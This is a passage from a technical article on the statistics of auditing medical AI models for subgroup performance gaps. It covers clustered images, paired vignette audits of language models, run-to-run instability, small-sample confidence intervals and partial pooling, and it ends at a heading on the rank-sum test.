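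An auditor can also use a formula instead of resampling. Nancy Obuchowski published one for AUROC in 1997, and *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* documents code for it. The method gives each image with the condition a value equal to the share of images without the condition that it outranks, and gives each image without the condition a corresponding value. It then adds up these values for each patient and computes the variance from the patient totals. For sensitivity and specificity, *Methods for calculating sensitivity and specificity of clustered data* (Genders, Spronk and colleagues, 2012) explains three approaches. An auditor can adjust the variance directly, fit a logistic model in which each patient has their own baseline, or use generalized estimating equations (GEE), which estimate the average across patients and correct its standard error for the correlation. An even simpler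 option is to keep one image per patient, but this discards data.

Clustering does not always change the interval much. In *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists*, readers made 4,500 judgments on dental X-rays, several per patient. A bootstrap over patients put one expert's false positive rate between 6.2% and 7.8%, the same interval that 4,062 independent judgments would give. Resampling patients did not widen the interval in this case, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

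Resampling by patient is impossible if the data do not show which images belong to the same patient. *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer* lacked this information and reported intervals that treat images as independent. Such intervals are best read as a minimum for the real uncertainty.

### An experiment with shuffled race labels

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of unit matters. Their main study compares error rates and AUROC between patient groups. To remove any real difference between the groups for this experiment, they took the chest X-ray test patients with a recorded race, about 15,000 people with 57,000 images, and shuffled the race labels among them. All images of a patient received the same label, and each group kept its number of patients. Any gap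 after the shuffle is due to chance, so a test at the 0.05 level should find a significant gap about 5% of the time.

They repeated the shuffle 100 times, each time testing 13 findings, such as pneumothorax, with classifiers built on two image encoders (networks that turn an image into numbers). For each measure, this gave 2,600 tests of whether the best-worst gap among four race groups was larger than chance would produce. One version of the test took its chance distribution from 1,000 resamples of patients with all their images. The other simulated 2,000 sets of group values from the image counts, as if every image were independent.

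| Measure | p < 0.05, patients resampled (95% interval) | p < 0.05, images counted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 6.2% (5.2 to 7.2) | 13.3% (11.8 to 14.8) |
| Sensitivity | 6.5% (5.5 to 7.6) | 20.7% (19.0 to 22.5) |
| FPR | 5.2% (4.2 to 6.1) | 52.0% (49.8 to 54.3) |

An auditor who counted images would thus have found a racial gap in FPR about half the time when there was none. The design effect explains most of this. Across the 117 chest X-ray models in the main analysis, resampling patients instead of counting images increased the gap expected by chance by a median factor of 2.10 for FPR, 1.44 for sensitivity and 1.18 for AUROC. Squaring these ratios gives approximate design effects of 4.4, 2.1 and 1.4. With a design effect of 4.4, a simple two-group test at the 0.05 level would find a gap 35% of the time when there was none, and comparing four groups raises that rate further.

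The FPR is affected most, probably because most X-rays lack any given finding, so a patient contributes more images to the FPR than to sensitivity. Its design effect even exceeds the average of 3.8 images per patient. That could not happen if all patients had the same number of images, so a minority with long series of X-rays probably accounts for much of the effect.

The AUROC result is harder to interpret because the image-count test also relies on an approximate formula for the variance of AUROC. In separate simulations with independent images and no true gap, Lotfinia and colleagues found that the test with this formula was significant in up to 31% of simulated studies. Some of the 13.3% may therefore come from the formula. The test simulates sensitivity and FPR with binomial counts, so they do not have this problem.

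The published intervals are probably too narrow as well. Lotfinia and colleagues computed them by resampling 1,300 shuffle-finding combinations, but the 13 findings in each shuffle share the same patients and shuffled labels. If results within a shuffle have a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 2.2, and the interval for AUROC with resampled patients runs from about 4.7% to 7.7%. The slight excess over 5% could then be noise, but the difference between 5% and 52% is too large to be explained that way.

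The test could still detect real gaps when patients were resampled. When Lotfinia and colleagues added random noise to the scores of the smallest shuffled group, creating a median AUROC gap of 0.078, the test was significant 64% of the time. For the real groups, 911 of 1,404 differences on chest X-rays were significant with resampled patients, compared with 1,036 with image counts.

Readers can also use their ratios to adjust published results that report only image counts. Lotfinia and colleagues multiplied the chance gaps in four such chest X-ray studies by similar ratios from their full set of 416 models, and 16 of 21 differences in sensitivity or FPR remained significant. This correction is rough because the right ratio depends on how many images each patient has in the study being corrected.

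### One clinical case, many answers

In audits of language models, researchers often write the demographic description themselves. They take a clinical case, describe the patient once as a Black woman and once as a White man, and compare the model's answers. The comparison is paired because every case appears in every group. A hard case lowers accuracy in every group, so its difficulty largely cancels when the auditor subtracts one group's accuracy from another's.

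*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) used 286 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*. Each case had eight versions, one for each combination of four race or ethnicity categories and two sexes. Three models answered each version three times under each of three prompts, both with text only and with images. This produced 123,552 responses, but they come from only 286 independent cases.

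If $n$ cases each receive $K$ answers per version, the variance of the average difference between versions A and B is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(\delta_i) + \frac{\overline{p_{iA}(1-p_{iA})} + \overline{p_{iB}(1-p_{iB})}}{K}\right]$$

Here $p_{iA}$ is the probability that the model answers version A of case $i$ correctly, $\delta_i$ is $p_{iA} - p_{iB}$, and the bars denote averages over cases. The first term reflects how much the effect of the description varies between cases, and only more cases can reduce it. The second term reflects run-to-run variation, which can be reduced with either more cases or more answers per case.

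*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging the answers to each question first and then computing the standard error across questions, because pooling all answers would treat repeats as independent. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, run-to-run variation usually exceeds the variation between questions, so repeated answers are worth collecting. On a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison could detect was 11 percentage points, and pairing and averaging together reduced it to between 2 and 4. Both papers compare two models, but the same arithmetic applies to comparing two descriptions given to one model.

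A bootstrap for this design draws cases with replacement and keeps all versions and answers of each drawn case. Drawing the two versions separately, as one would for two groups of real patients, breaks the pairing and usually widens the interval. Sometimes the cases are also related to each other. In a reading test that Miller examined, 9,622 questions referred to only 588 passages, and accounting for this tripled the standard error. An auditor who writes ten variants of one vignette should therefore draw original vignettes rather than individual variants. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that can resample such clusters.

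Horiuchi and colleagues used different units for their bias tests and their accuracy intervals. They tested for bias with GEE, which allow for correlation within a case. For GPT-5 with text and the basic prompt, the odds ratio for a correct diagnosis in Asian compared with White men was 1.04, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.17. Independent answers would have given a wider interval, roughly 0.81 to 1.33, so these tests benefited from the pairing. The model's accuracy for Asian men was 82.1%, with an interval from 79.3% to 84.5%. That is about as wide as 858 independent answers (286 cases times three runs) would give. If the three runs of a case nearly always agree, the interval should be about 1.7 times as wide.

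The evidence for bias in this study is weak even with the better unit. Horiuchi and colleagues made 288 comparisons of race and sex without correcting for their number, and 14 were significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. They still conclude that the models showed racial and sex biases.

### Separating run-to-run variation from bias

Some audits count how often the model's decision changes when the description changes. This flip rate is hard to interpret because a model that samples its answers can also change its decision when the input is identical. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens using FairMedAgent, their software for auditing clinical agents (language models that take a series of actions, such as triage, ordering tests and prescribing).

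They ran 16 invented vignettes ten times each with identical prompts and recorded six yes-or-no actions. Ten runs form 45 pairs, so 16 vignettes and six actions give 4,320 comparisons. The action differed in 374 of these (8.7%), a rate they call the instability floor. It was lowest for transfer to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for caution about controlled substances (17.9%), for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

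Bellibatlu and colleagues used the vignette as the unit of analysis. Resampling whole vignettes gave an interval from 5.6% to 11.7%, whereas treating the 4,320 comparisons as independent would have given 7.8% to 9.5%. The difference corresponds to a design effect of about 13. The correlation within vignettes is only about 0.045, but it has a large effect because each vignette contributes 270 comparisons.

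A small pilot shows how an auditor could mistake run-to-run variation for bias. Across four vignettes and six actions, changing the patient description to a Black woman on Medicaid flipped 6 of 24 decisions, while repeating the original description flipped 5. The prescribing prompt was accidentally worded differently in the reference runs, which affects both counts. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not claim a disparity from these data.

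A flip rate close to the floor does not show that the model is fair, however. If the model takes an action with probability $p_0$ under one description and $p_1$ under the other, the expected flip rate is

$$p_0(1-p_1) + p_1(1-p_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}(f_0 + f_1) + (p_1 - p_0)^2, \qquad f = 2p(1-p)$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the floors under the two descriptions. The effect of the description enters only as its square. If a changed description raises the probability of an opioid prescription from 0.50 to 0.60, the expected flip rate is 0.50. That is exactly the floor under the original description, so an auditor who measured only that floor would see no sign of the change.

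The direction of the flips is more informative. The exact McNemar test uses only the vignettes in which the two versions led to different actions, and tests whether one direction is more common than expected if both were equally likely. It is valid with a single run per version, but it needs many vignettes. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated a description that shifts the probability of an action by 0.10 in the same direction in every vignette. The test detected this shift in 0.4% of simulations with 16 vignettes, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300.

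The test can miss the effect of a description that raises the probability in some vignettes and lowers it in others. When the two halves of the set shifted by 0.10 in opposite directions, the test was significant in only 5% of simulations, even with 300 vignettes. To find such effects, an auditor has to run both versions of each vignette many times and estimate the difference for each vignette separately.

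These runs should use the settings of the deployed system. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting it to zero removed the floor in three of four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a model on a commercial server still gave conflicting answers in 2.3% of comparisons. If the deployed system samples its answers, an audit at temperature zero tests a different decision rule, under which a small change in probability either flips a given decision every time or never flips it.

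## Intervals for subgroups with very few cases

Suppose the small group in the invented audit had only eight cases and the model detected all of them. Every bootstrap resample would be identical, as with the 13 missed cases in the Stanford audit, so the 95% interval for sensitivity would run from 1.00 to 1.00. An exact binomial calculation gives 0.63 to 1.00 for the same data, because a model with a true sensitivity of 0.63 would still detect all eight cases 2.5% of the time.

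The error also affects the gap. The majority's sensitivity is 0.85, so the gap is −0.15, and its bootstrap interval runs from about −0.2 to −0.1 because only the majority's value varies between resamples. An auditor would conclude from eight patients that the model works significantly better in the small group. If the true sensitivity were 0.85 in both groups, the model would detect all eight cases in 27% of audits, and the auditor would reach this false conclusion in each of them.

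### How the bootstrap fails

The bootstrap estimates sampling variability from the observed sensitivity, and the variance $p(1-p)/n$ shrinks as that sensitivity approaches 0 or 1. When the model happens to do too well on a sample, the estimate is therefore too high and the interval too narrow. With eight cases and a true sensitivity of 0.85, the 95% percentile interval covers the true value in only 72% of samples. Nearly all of the misses come from samples in which the model detected every case.

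Discreteness adds a less predictable error. With 20 cases, a resampled sensitivity can only be a multiple of 0.05, and so can the ends of the interval. Coverage is 96% if the true sensitivity is 0.85, but only 84% if it is 0.84. A model with a true sensitivity of 0.84 detects 19 of the 20 cases about 12% of the time, and the interval then starts at exactly 0.85, just above the true value.

A third problem is empty cells in the table of detected and missed cases. Resampling can't fill a cell that is empty in the data, and it often empties a cell that holds one or two patients. If the model missed one of 20 cases, 36% of resamples contain no missed case. Sensitivity in those resamples is simply 1.00, but a ratio of two groups' miss rates is undefined if the zero is in the denominator. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* describes the resulting resampled gaps as skewed and discrete,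 with intervals that are off-centre and too narrow.

In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) used simulations to measure interval coverage for samples of 10 to 250 cases and true proportions from 0.50 to 0.95. The simple formula often had coverage below 90% when the proportion was high and the sample was smaller than 50, and in some settings coverage was 60% or less. The percentile bootstrap was also erratic, and it rarely reached 95% coverage at any sample size when the true proportion was 0.95. BCa intervals did better, but their coverage was still too low in small samples with high proportions.

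The F1 score needs even more data because it depends on the few patients who have the condition or whom the model flags. When 10% of the sample had the condition, the percentile bootstrap's coverage rarely reached 90% with total samples of 30 to 100 and was often below 95% with samples of 100 to 300.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, found the same weakness in hospital records. They drew 20 test sets of 5,000 admissions from a large set of diabetes records and divided each test set into 32 groups by race, age and sex. Percentile bootstrap intervals contained the true values much less often than they should have. Intervals from the simple formula had the same problem when they used each group's own variance, but had close to nominal coverage when the variance was pooled across groups.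 With a pooled variance, a group with eight detected cases out of eight gets a standard error of about 0.13 instead of zero.

### Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals for one proportion

The simple formula computes the standard error from the observed proportion $\hat p$. The Wilson interval instead asks, for each candidate value $p$, whether $\hat p$ lies within $z = 1.96$ standard errors of it, using the standard error that would apply if $p$ were the true value. The interval contains every candidate that passes:

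$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{n\hat p + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p) + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

The centre of the Wilson interval is the proportion that would result from adding $z^2$ (about four) imaginary patients to the data, half detected and half missed. With 14 of 20 cases detected, the centre is 0.67 and the interval runs from 0.48 to 0.85. For the simpler Agresti-Coull interval, the auditor adds two detected and two missed cases and then applies the simple formula. The upper end of this interval can exceed 1, as it does for 8 of 8, and the auditor then cuts it off at 1.

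The Clopper-Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities directly. If the model detects $x$ of $n$ cases, the limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

$$P(X \ge x \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le x \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

Software computes the limits as quantiles of the beta distribution. The lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta($x$, $n-x+1$) and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta($x+1$, $n-x$). When the model detects every case, the upper limit is 1 and the lower limit is $0.025^{1/n}$, which gives the 0.63 for eight cases. People call this interval exact because its coverage is never below 95%, whatever the true proportion. The coverage is usually above 95%, so the interval is somewhat wider than necessary.

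| Detected / cases | Percentile bootstrap | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 8 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.68 to 1.00 | 0.63 to 1.00 |
| 7 / 8 | 0.63 to 1.00 | 0.53 to 0.98 | 0.47 to 1.00 |
| 14 / 20 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.48 to 0.85 | 0.46 to 0.88 |
| 0 / 13 (men in the Stanford audit) | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.23 | 0.00 to 0.25 |
| 2 / 22 (the men and women together) | 0.00 to 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.28 | 0.01 to 0.29 |

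The interval that Lu and colleagues reported for 0 positive labels among 27 patients matches the Clopper-Pearson formula, so they already had a suitable method for the 13 men.

With eight cases and a true sensitivity of 0.85, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals have 98% coverage, compared with 72% for the percentile bootstrap. In Anglin's simulations, Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals had coverage near or above 95% even in small samples, and were slightly narrower than Clopper-Pearson intervals. André and colleagues also found that Wilson intervals had better coverage than the bootstrap for the accuracy of medical imaging models, although the difference was small with about 50 or more cases. Any of the three formulas is a reasonable choice for sensitivity, specificity or accuracy, but Clopper-Pearson is the safest if an auditor wants guaranteed coverage.

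None of these formulas applies to F1, so Anglin proposes adding one imaginary patient to each of the four cells (true and false positives, true and false negatives) before drawing the bootstrap resamples. This raised coverage to about 95% in almost all settings. For a single proportion, the auditor adds one success and one failure, so 8 of 8 becomes 9 of 10 and the percentile interval runs from 0.70 to 1.00.

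The formulas also assume independent cases. If patients contribute several images each, Anglin recommends replacing $n$ in the Wilson formula with the effective sample size multiplied by $(1.96/t)^2$, where $t$ is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of patients minus one. In the earlier example of 20 images from five patients, the effective sample size was 8 and $t$ is 2.78, so the adjusted size is 4. For a sensitivity of 0.70, the Wilson interval widens from 0.48–0.85, when all 20 images are treated as independent, to 0.27–0.94.

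Anglin's results also show an exception to the advice to resample only patients. With 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, a bootstrap that resampled only people had 91.7% coverage, even with imaginary observations added. Also resampling the texts within each drawn person raised coverage to 94.7%, because the extra variance made up for the small number of people. With about three texts per person, resampling both people and texts made the intervals too wide.

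### Newcombe's interval for a gap

In 1998 the statistician Robert Newcombe published a way to combine two Wilson intervals into an interval for a difference. Let $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ be the two sensitivities, $l_1, u_1$ and $l_2, u_2$ their Wilson limits, and $d = \hat p_1 - \hat p_2$ the gap. The limits for the gap are

$$d - \sqrt{(\hat p_1 - l_1)^2 + (u_2 - \hat p_2)^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad d + \sqrt{(u_1 - \hat p_1)^2 + (\hat p_2 - l_2)^2}$$

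The formula adds squares, like the one for the standard error of a difference, but it uses separate distances for the lower and upper limits. The true gap would be smaller than the observed gap if the majority's true sensitivity were lower or the small group's were higher, so the lower limit uses the distances $\hat p_1 - l_1$ and $u_2 - \hat p_2$.

In the invented audit, the Wilson intervals are 0.80 to 0.89 for the majority and 0.48 to 0.85 for the small group. With unrounded limits, the interval for the gap is

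$$0.15 - \sqrt{0.051^2 + 0.155^2} = -0.01 \qquad\text{to}\qquad 0.15 + \sqrt{0.040^2 + 0.219^2} = 0.37$$

The simple formula gave −0.06 to 0.36. Newcombe's lower limit is closer to zero because the Wilson interval extends only 0.15 above the small group's observed sensitivity but 0.22 below it. The observed sensitivity of 0.70 is more likely to be far too high than far too low. Newcombe's interval still includes zero, so the conclusion stays the same, but one more missed case in the small group would move the lower limit above zero.

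The method also works when the bootstrap fails. When the model detects all 8 cases in the small group, Newcombe's interval for the gap runs from −0.20 to 0.18, so the data are consistent with the model performing either much better or much worse in that group.

### AUROC: DeLong and Newcombe

The usual interval for AUROC comes from a method published by DeLong and colleagues in 1988. It starts with the same values as the clustered method described earlier: $V_i$ is the share of non-cases that case $i$ outranks, and $W_j$ is the share of cases that outrank non-case $j$ (ties count as half). The average of either set is the AUROC. With $m$ cases and $n$ non-cases, and $s_V^2$ and $s_W^2$ as the sample variances of the two sets, the variance of the AUROC is

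$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat A) = \frac{s_V^2}{m} + \frac{s_W^2}{n}$$

If every case scores higher than every non-case, all the values are 1, both variances are zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 1.00, as in the 8-of-8 example. Sutariya and Petersen cite simulations in which DeLong's method had very poor coverage in small groups and under perfect separation. Their software therefore switches to a method by Newcombe when a group has 50 or fewer samples or an AUROC of 1.

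Newcombe's method for AUROC uses Wilson's idea. It keeps every candidate value $A$ that satisfies

$$|\hat A - A| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{mn}\left[1 + N^*\left(\frac{1-A}{2-A} + \frac{A}{1+A}\right)\right]}, \qquad N^* = \frac{m+n}{2} - 1$$

The variance depends on the candidate AUROC rather than the observed one, so it doesn't vanish when the observed AUROC is 1. The two limits have no closed-form solution, but a computer finds them immediately. For a subgroup of 8 cases and 40 non-cases that the model separates perfectly, DeLong's interval is 1.00 to 1.00 and Newcombe's is 0.85 to 1.00. With 400 non-cases, Newcombe's lower limit would rise only to 0.88, because most of the uncertainty comes from having just eight cases. The interval is approximate because the variance formula assumes a shape for the score distributions. To get an interval for the gap between two separate groups, an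 auditor can put their AUROCs and limits into Newcombe's square-root formula for proportions.

### Size-adaptive testing

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* proposes different methods for large and small groups. The auditor first counts the patients in four cells. For sensitivity, these are the detected and missed cases in the subgroup and the detected and missed cases among everyone else. If every cell holds at least 30 patients, the auditor uses the simple normal-theory interval. Otherwise, they use a Bayesian method, which combines the counts with a prior distribution (how plausible each value is before seeing the data) to get a posterior distribution.

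The Bayesian method gives the four cell probabilities a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution for probabilities that sum to one. The default prior is flat, with parameters (1, 1, 1, 1), so the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the observed counts plus one. The auditor draws many sets of probabilities from the posterior, computes the gap for each and takes the middle 95% of the gaps as a credible interval. If the interval excludes zero, the auditor reports a gap.

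The smallest cell in the invented audit contains six missed cases, so the Bayesian method applies. The posterior for the small group's sensitivity is Beta(15, 7), with a mean of 0.68. Both ends of the credible interval for the gap are within 0.01 of those of Newcombe's interval. For 8 detected cases out of 8, the credible interval for sensitivity runs from 0.66 to 1.00.

The paper compares the methods on census data, where a model predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year and the gap is the difference in the rate of positive predictions. These are the 95% intervals for four groups:

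| Group size | Normal theory | Bootstrap | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
| 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.203 to 0.073 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.178 to −0.118 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
| 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.130 to −0.098 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

For a subgroup of two people, the normal-theory and bootstrap intervals are far too narrow, while the Bayesian interval is suitably wide. But the Bayesian interval doesn't contain the observed gap of about −0.198. With a flat prior, a credible interval that cuts off 2.5% at each end never includes a rate of exactly zero, even when the observed rate is zero.

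The prior also determines most of the result in such a small group. Switching to a prior based on frequencies in the training data lowered the upper limit for the group of two from 0.488 to between 0.000 and 0.037, depending on the prior's strength. In the group of 210, changing the prior moved the limits by little more than 0.01.

The paper also calculates when a group is too small for any result, however extreme, to count as evidence of a gap, and calls this range the "no-power" zone. If the model gives a negative prediction to 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members, all with negative predictions, before the test can show a disadvantage. If that rate is 30%, a group of 10 needs six negative predictions for the test to show one.

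These thresholds are too lenient for some small groups. If the true rate of negative predictions is 30% in both groups, at least six of ten people would get a negative prediction 4.7% of the time, while a two-sided test at 0.05 should allow about 2.5% in each direction. The problem grows when negative results are rarer. If the small group in the invented audit had a single case and the model missed it, the credible interval for the gap would just exclude zero, and the auditor would report unfairness based on one patient. A model with a sensitivity of 0.85 for everyone would miss that patient 15% of the time. The paper describes its Bayesian intervals as calibrated for any sample size, but a flat prior cannot guarantee calibration for every true rate. For groups this small, Newcombe's interval is a useful check.

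Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, object to Bayesian fairness measures more generally. They accept that such models may give more accurate estimates, but argue that the estimates don't permit the same statistical analysis and ethical evaluation as a confidence interval. This matters in a dispute because a developer and a patient group could reach different credible intervals from the same data by choosing different priors, whereas a confidence interval has a stated error rate over repeated audits.

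### Partial pooling

All the methods so far estimate a small group's performance almost entirely from its own patients. Partial pooling also uses the other groups, on the assumption that a model's performance in one group says something about its performance in the rest. In the simplest version, the true group values $\mu_a$ scatter around a common mean $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$, and the observed value $Z_a$ scatters around $\mu_a$ with sampling variance $\sigma_a^2$. The best estimate under this model is a compromise:

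$$\hat\mu_a = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_a^2}\,(Z_a - \mu)$$

The fraction is the weight on the group's own data. It is close to 1 for a large group and close to 0 for a tiny one, so noisy estimates shrink further towards the mean. The empirical Bayes version estimates $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ from the audit itself. Herlihy and colleagues use the following formula for $G$ groups with $n$ cases in total, where $\hat\mu_0$ is the overall sensitivity and $\hat\sigma^2$ the average of $p(1-p)$ over all cases:

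$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{\sum_a n_a (Z_a - \hat\mu_0)^2 - (G-1)\,\hat\sigma^2}{n - \sum_a n_a^2 / n}$$

The numerator is the observed spread between groups minus the spread that chance alone would produce. If the result is negative, the auditor sets it to zero.

Two groups are too few to estimate a spread, so suppose the invented audit has two more, with 54 of 60 and 30 of 40 cases detected. The overall sensitivity is now 0.839 and $\hat\sigma^2$ is 0.1325. The numerator of $\hat\tau^2$ is 0.956 − 3 × 0.1325 = 0.558 and the denominator is 184.4, so $\hat\tau^2$ is 0.0030 and true sensitivities typically differ from the mean by about 0.055. For the small group, the sampling variance is 0.1325/20 = 0.0066 and the weight on its own result is 0.0030/(0.0030 + 0.0066) = 0.31. The common mean, which gives more weight to more precise groups, is 0.82. The small group's observed sensitivity is 0.12 below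 this mean, so its estimate becomes 0.82 − 0.31 × 0.12 = 0.78.

| Group | Detected / cases | Observed sensitivity | Weight on own data | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 204 / 240 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Group B | 54 / 60 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Group C | 30 / 40 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Small group | 14 / 20 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The gap between the majority and the small group falls from 0.15 to 0.06. The size of this drop depends heavily on $\tau^2$, which is hard to estimate from only four groups. A test of whether the four sensitivities differ gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the data are also compatible with a $\tau^2$ of zero, which would give every group the same estimate.

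When a subgroup is defined by several attributes, data from patients who share some of them can give a better estimate of its performance than one common mean. An estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can draw on other Hispanic patients, other women and other patients over 80. The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues does this with a linear model of the performance measure. It has a term for each race, age band and sex, a term for each full subgroup, and optional terms for clinical features such as previous hospital visits. A penalty on the size of the coefficients pulls the estimates towards a common value. Because each subgroup has its own term, the model can still reproduce that subgroup's raw value if the data are strong enough.

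In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) fit a statistical model, which they call an evaluation model, that predicts the medical model's risk scores from the patient's true outcome, subgroup and clinical data. They then simulate scores from the evaluation model and use them to compute AUROC, FPR or precision. The same evaluation model can be used for all measures, but the method doesn't work for systems that produce no scores.

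### Measured gains

These methods reduce the average error, most of all in small groups. Miller and colleagues tested theirs on a simulated population of five million people with a known cardiovascular risk, using samples of 1,000 to 10,000. In each of six scenarios, at least one evaluation model gave more accurate estimates than the raw group values. They also drew samples of 5,000 from 96,229 hospital admissions of diabetes patients and compared the estimates with the values in the full data. The gains were again largest in the smallest groups.

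The intervals were less reliable. Miller and colleagues report that they were slightly overconfident, and Herlihy and colleagues, who tested the same method on records from the same source, found coverage well below the stated level. An unsuitable evaluation model can also make the estimates less accurate. When the simulated scores depended on combinations of attributes but the evaluation model treated each attribute separately, its AUROC estimates had much larger errors than the raw values, even in some large groups.

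In Herlihy and colleagues' 20 diabetes test sets, structured regression and empirical Bayes were both much more accurate than raw values for six measures, including FPR and AUROC. Structured regression tended to be best in groups of 25 or fewer patients. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower than standard ones with pooled variance, and their average coverage was close to the stated level. A 20% narrower interval is equivalent to having about 56% more patients, which is still far from enough to make a group of ten informative.

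*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) is a related method that can also use other organisations' audits of the same model. Each organisation shares only its group averages and counts, which would suit hospitals that can't exchange patient records. On the diabetes data, the version that uses a single audit was more accurate than structured regression, again mainly in small groups. Khodak and colleagues tested the version that combines audits on an income model trained in California and applied to 50 other US states and territories. With a tenth of the data, sharing improved the estimates for 48 of the 50 and roughly halved the error in a typical one, and even one additional audit helped. They have not shown gains this large for a medical model, and differences in equipment and patients between hospitals may weaken the benefit.

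### Can pooling hide a group that truly differs?

The main objection to pooling in a fairness audit is that it shrinks the differences the auditor is looking for. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates lean towards "less disparity" and could make a model look fairer than it is.

If the small group's true sensitivity in the four-group example is 0.70, and the common mean and weight stay fixed at 0.82 and 0.31, the pooled estimate will average 0.78 over repeated audits. Its typical error (the root mean square) is 0.09, slightly smaller than the raw estimate's 0.10. But the raw estimate errs equally in both directions, while the pooled one is nearly always too high. A method can therefore have a smaller typical error and still consistently understate the harm to the group that fares worst.

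Khodak and colleagues reply that auditors should look at confidence intervals as well as estimates. This is sound, but the interval has to account for the shrinkage. The posterior from the simple model gives the small group an interval of 0.78 ± 0.09. If the true sensitivity is 0.70, such intervals contain it in only 58% of audits. They have 95% coverage on average over groups drawn from the assumed distribution, because higher coverage for groups near the mean offsets lower coverage for outliers. Herlihy and colleagues warn that ordinary bootstrap intervals around their penalised estimates are too narrow, so they use a two-stage bootstrap instead. The coverage they report is also an average over all groups, so it doesn't show how good the coverage is for an unusual one.

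A stronger reply is that auditors can check the assumption behind the pooling. Miller and colleagues test whether the evaluation model predicts each group's held-out scores better than a simple smoothed distribution of that group's own scores. If the model does worse in a group, they revise it or return to the raw estimate. In their simulations, this check identified the cases where pooling had done damage. Herlihy and colleagues test whether adding terms for combinations of attributes improves the fit. In speech recognition data, they found a combined effect of race and sex when they treated 4,282 audio clips as independent, but not when they averaged the clips from each of the 105 speakers. They concluded that the data could not rule out the effect.

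The checks have least power in the smallest groups, which are the ones that pooling changes most. A check on eight patients can rarely detect a departure from the common pattern. Pooled estimates are therefore useful for deciding where to collect more data, but they are weak grounds for declaring a model fair to a particular group. An audit that reports them should also give the raw counts and an unpooled interval. Miller and colleagues add that pooling makes the group estimates correlated, so an auditor can't compute the uncertainty of a gap as if the estimates were independent.

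### Minimum group sizes

Many auditors avoid these problems by leaving out small groups or merging them into a category such as "other". In a test set of 5,000 diabetes admissions, Herlihy and colleagues found fewer than 10 patients in 8 of the 32 groups, including only six Hispanic women over 80. A minimum size of 25 would remove nearly half of the groups from the audit. Merging can be just as misleading. If the model detects 8 of 8 cases in one group and 4 of 8 in another, the merged group has a sensitivity of 0.75, although the separate sensitivities are 1 and 0.5.

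There is no standard minimum subgroup size, and Sutariya and Petersen's software lets the user choose one. A minimum number of patients is too weak a rule for sensitivity, which depends only on the cases. A minimum number of cases is not enough either. The 13 men in the Stanford audit passed the auditors' threshold of ten, but their interval still had zero width.

The size-adaptive procedure counts the smallest cell instead, which fits the way the bootstrap and normal-theory intervals fail. Its threshold of 30 is demanding, since at a sensitivity of 0.70 a group would need about 100 cases to have 30 missed ones. But the exact threshold seems to matter little. On repeated splits of the census data, the procedure reported 1,159 gaps with a threshold of 1, 1,118 with 5, 1,098 with 10 and 1,097 with 30, and the total barely changed up to a threshold of 1,000.

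The auditor uses that threshold to choose a method, which is a better purpose for a size rule than deciding which groups to report. If the model detects both cases in a group of two, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.16 to 1.00. This width shows readers that the audit provides almost no information about that group. If the audit omitted the group, they might assume that the model works there as well as anywhere else. A minimum size is still reasonable for formal tests if the auditor sets it before seeing the results.

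## The one-tailed rank-sum test and what it tests

Auditors often use the rank-sum test to formally compare two small groups. It replaces each patient's value with its position in the sorted list of all patients' values, so it doesn't require a bell-shaped distribution. With a handful of patients, the auditor can find the p-value by counting. Frank Wilcoxon proposed the test in 1945, and Henry Mann and Donald Whitney published an equivalent version in 1947, so it is also called the Mann-Whitney U test.

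### Working the test by hand

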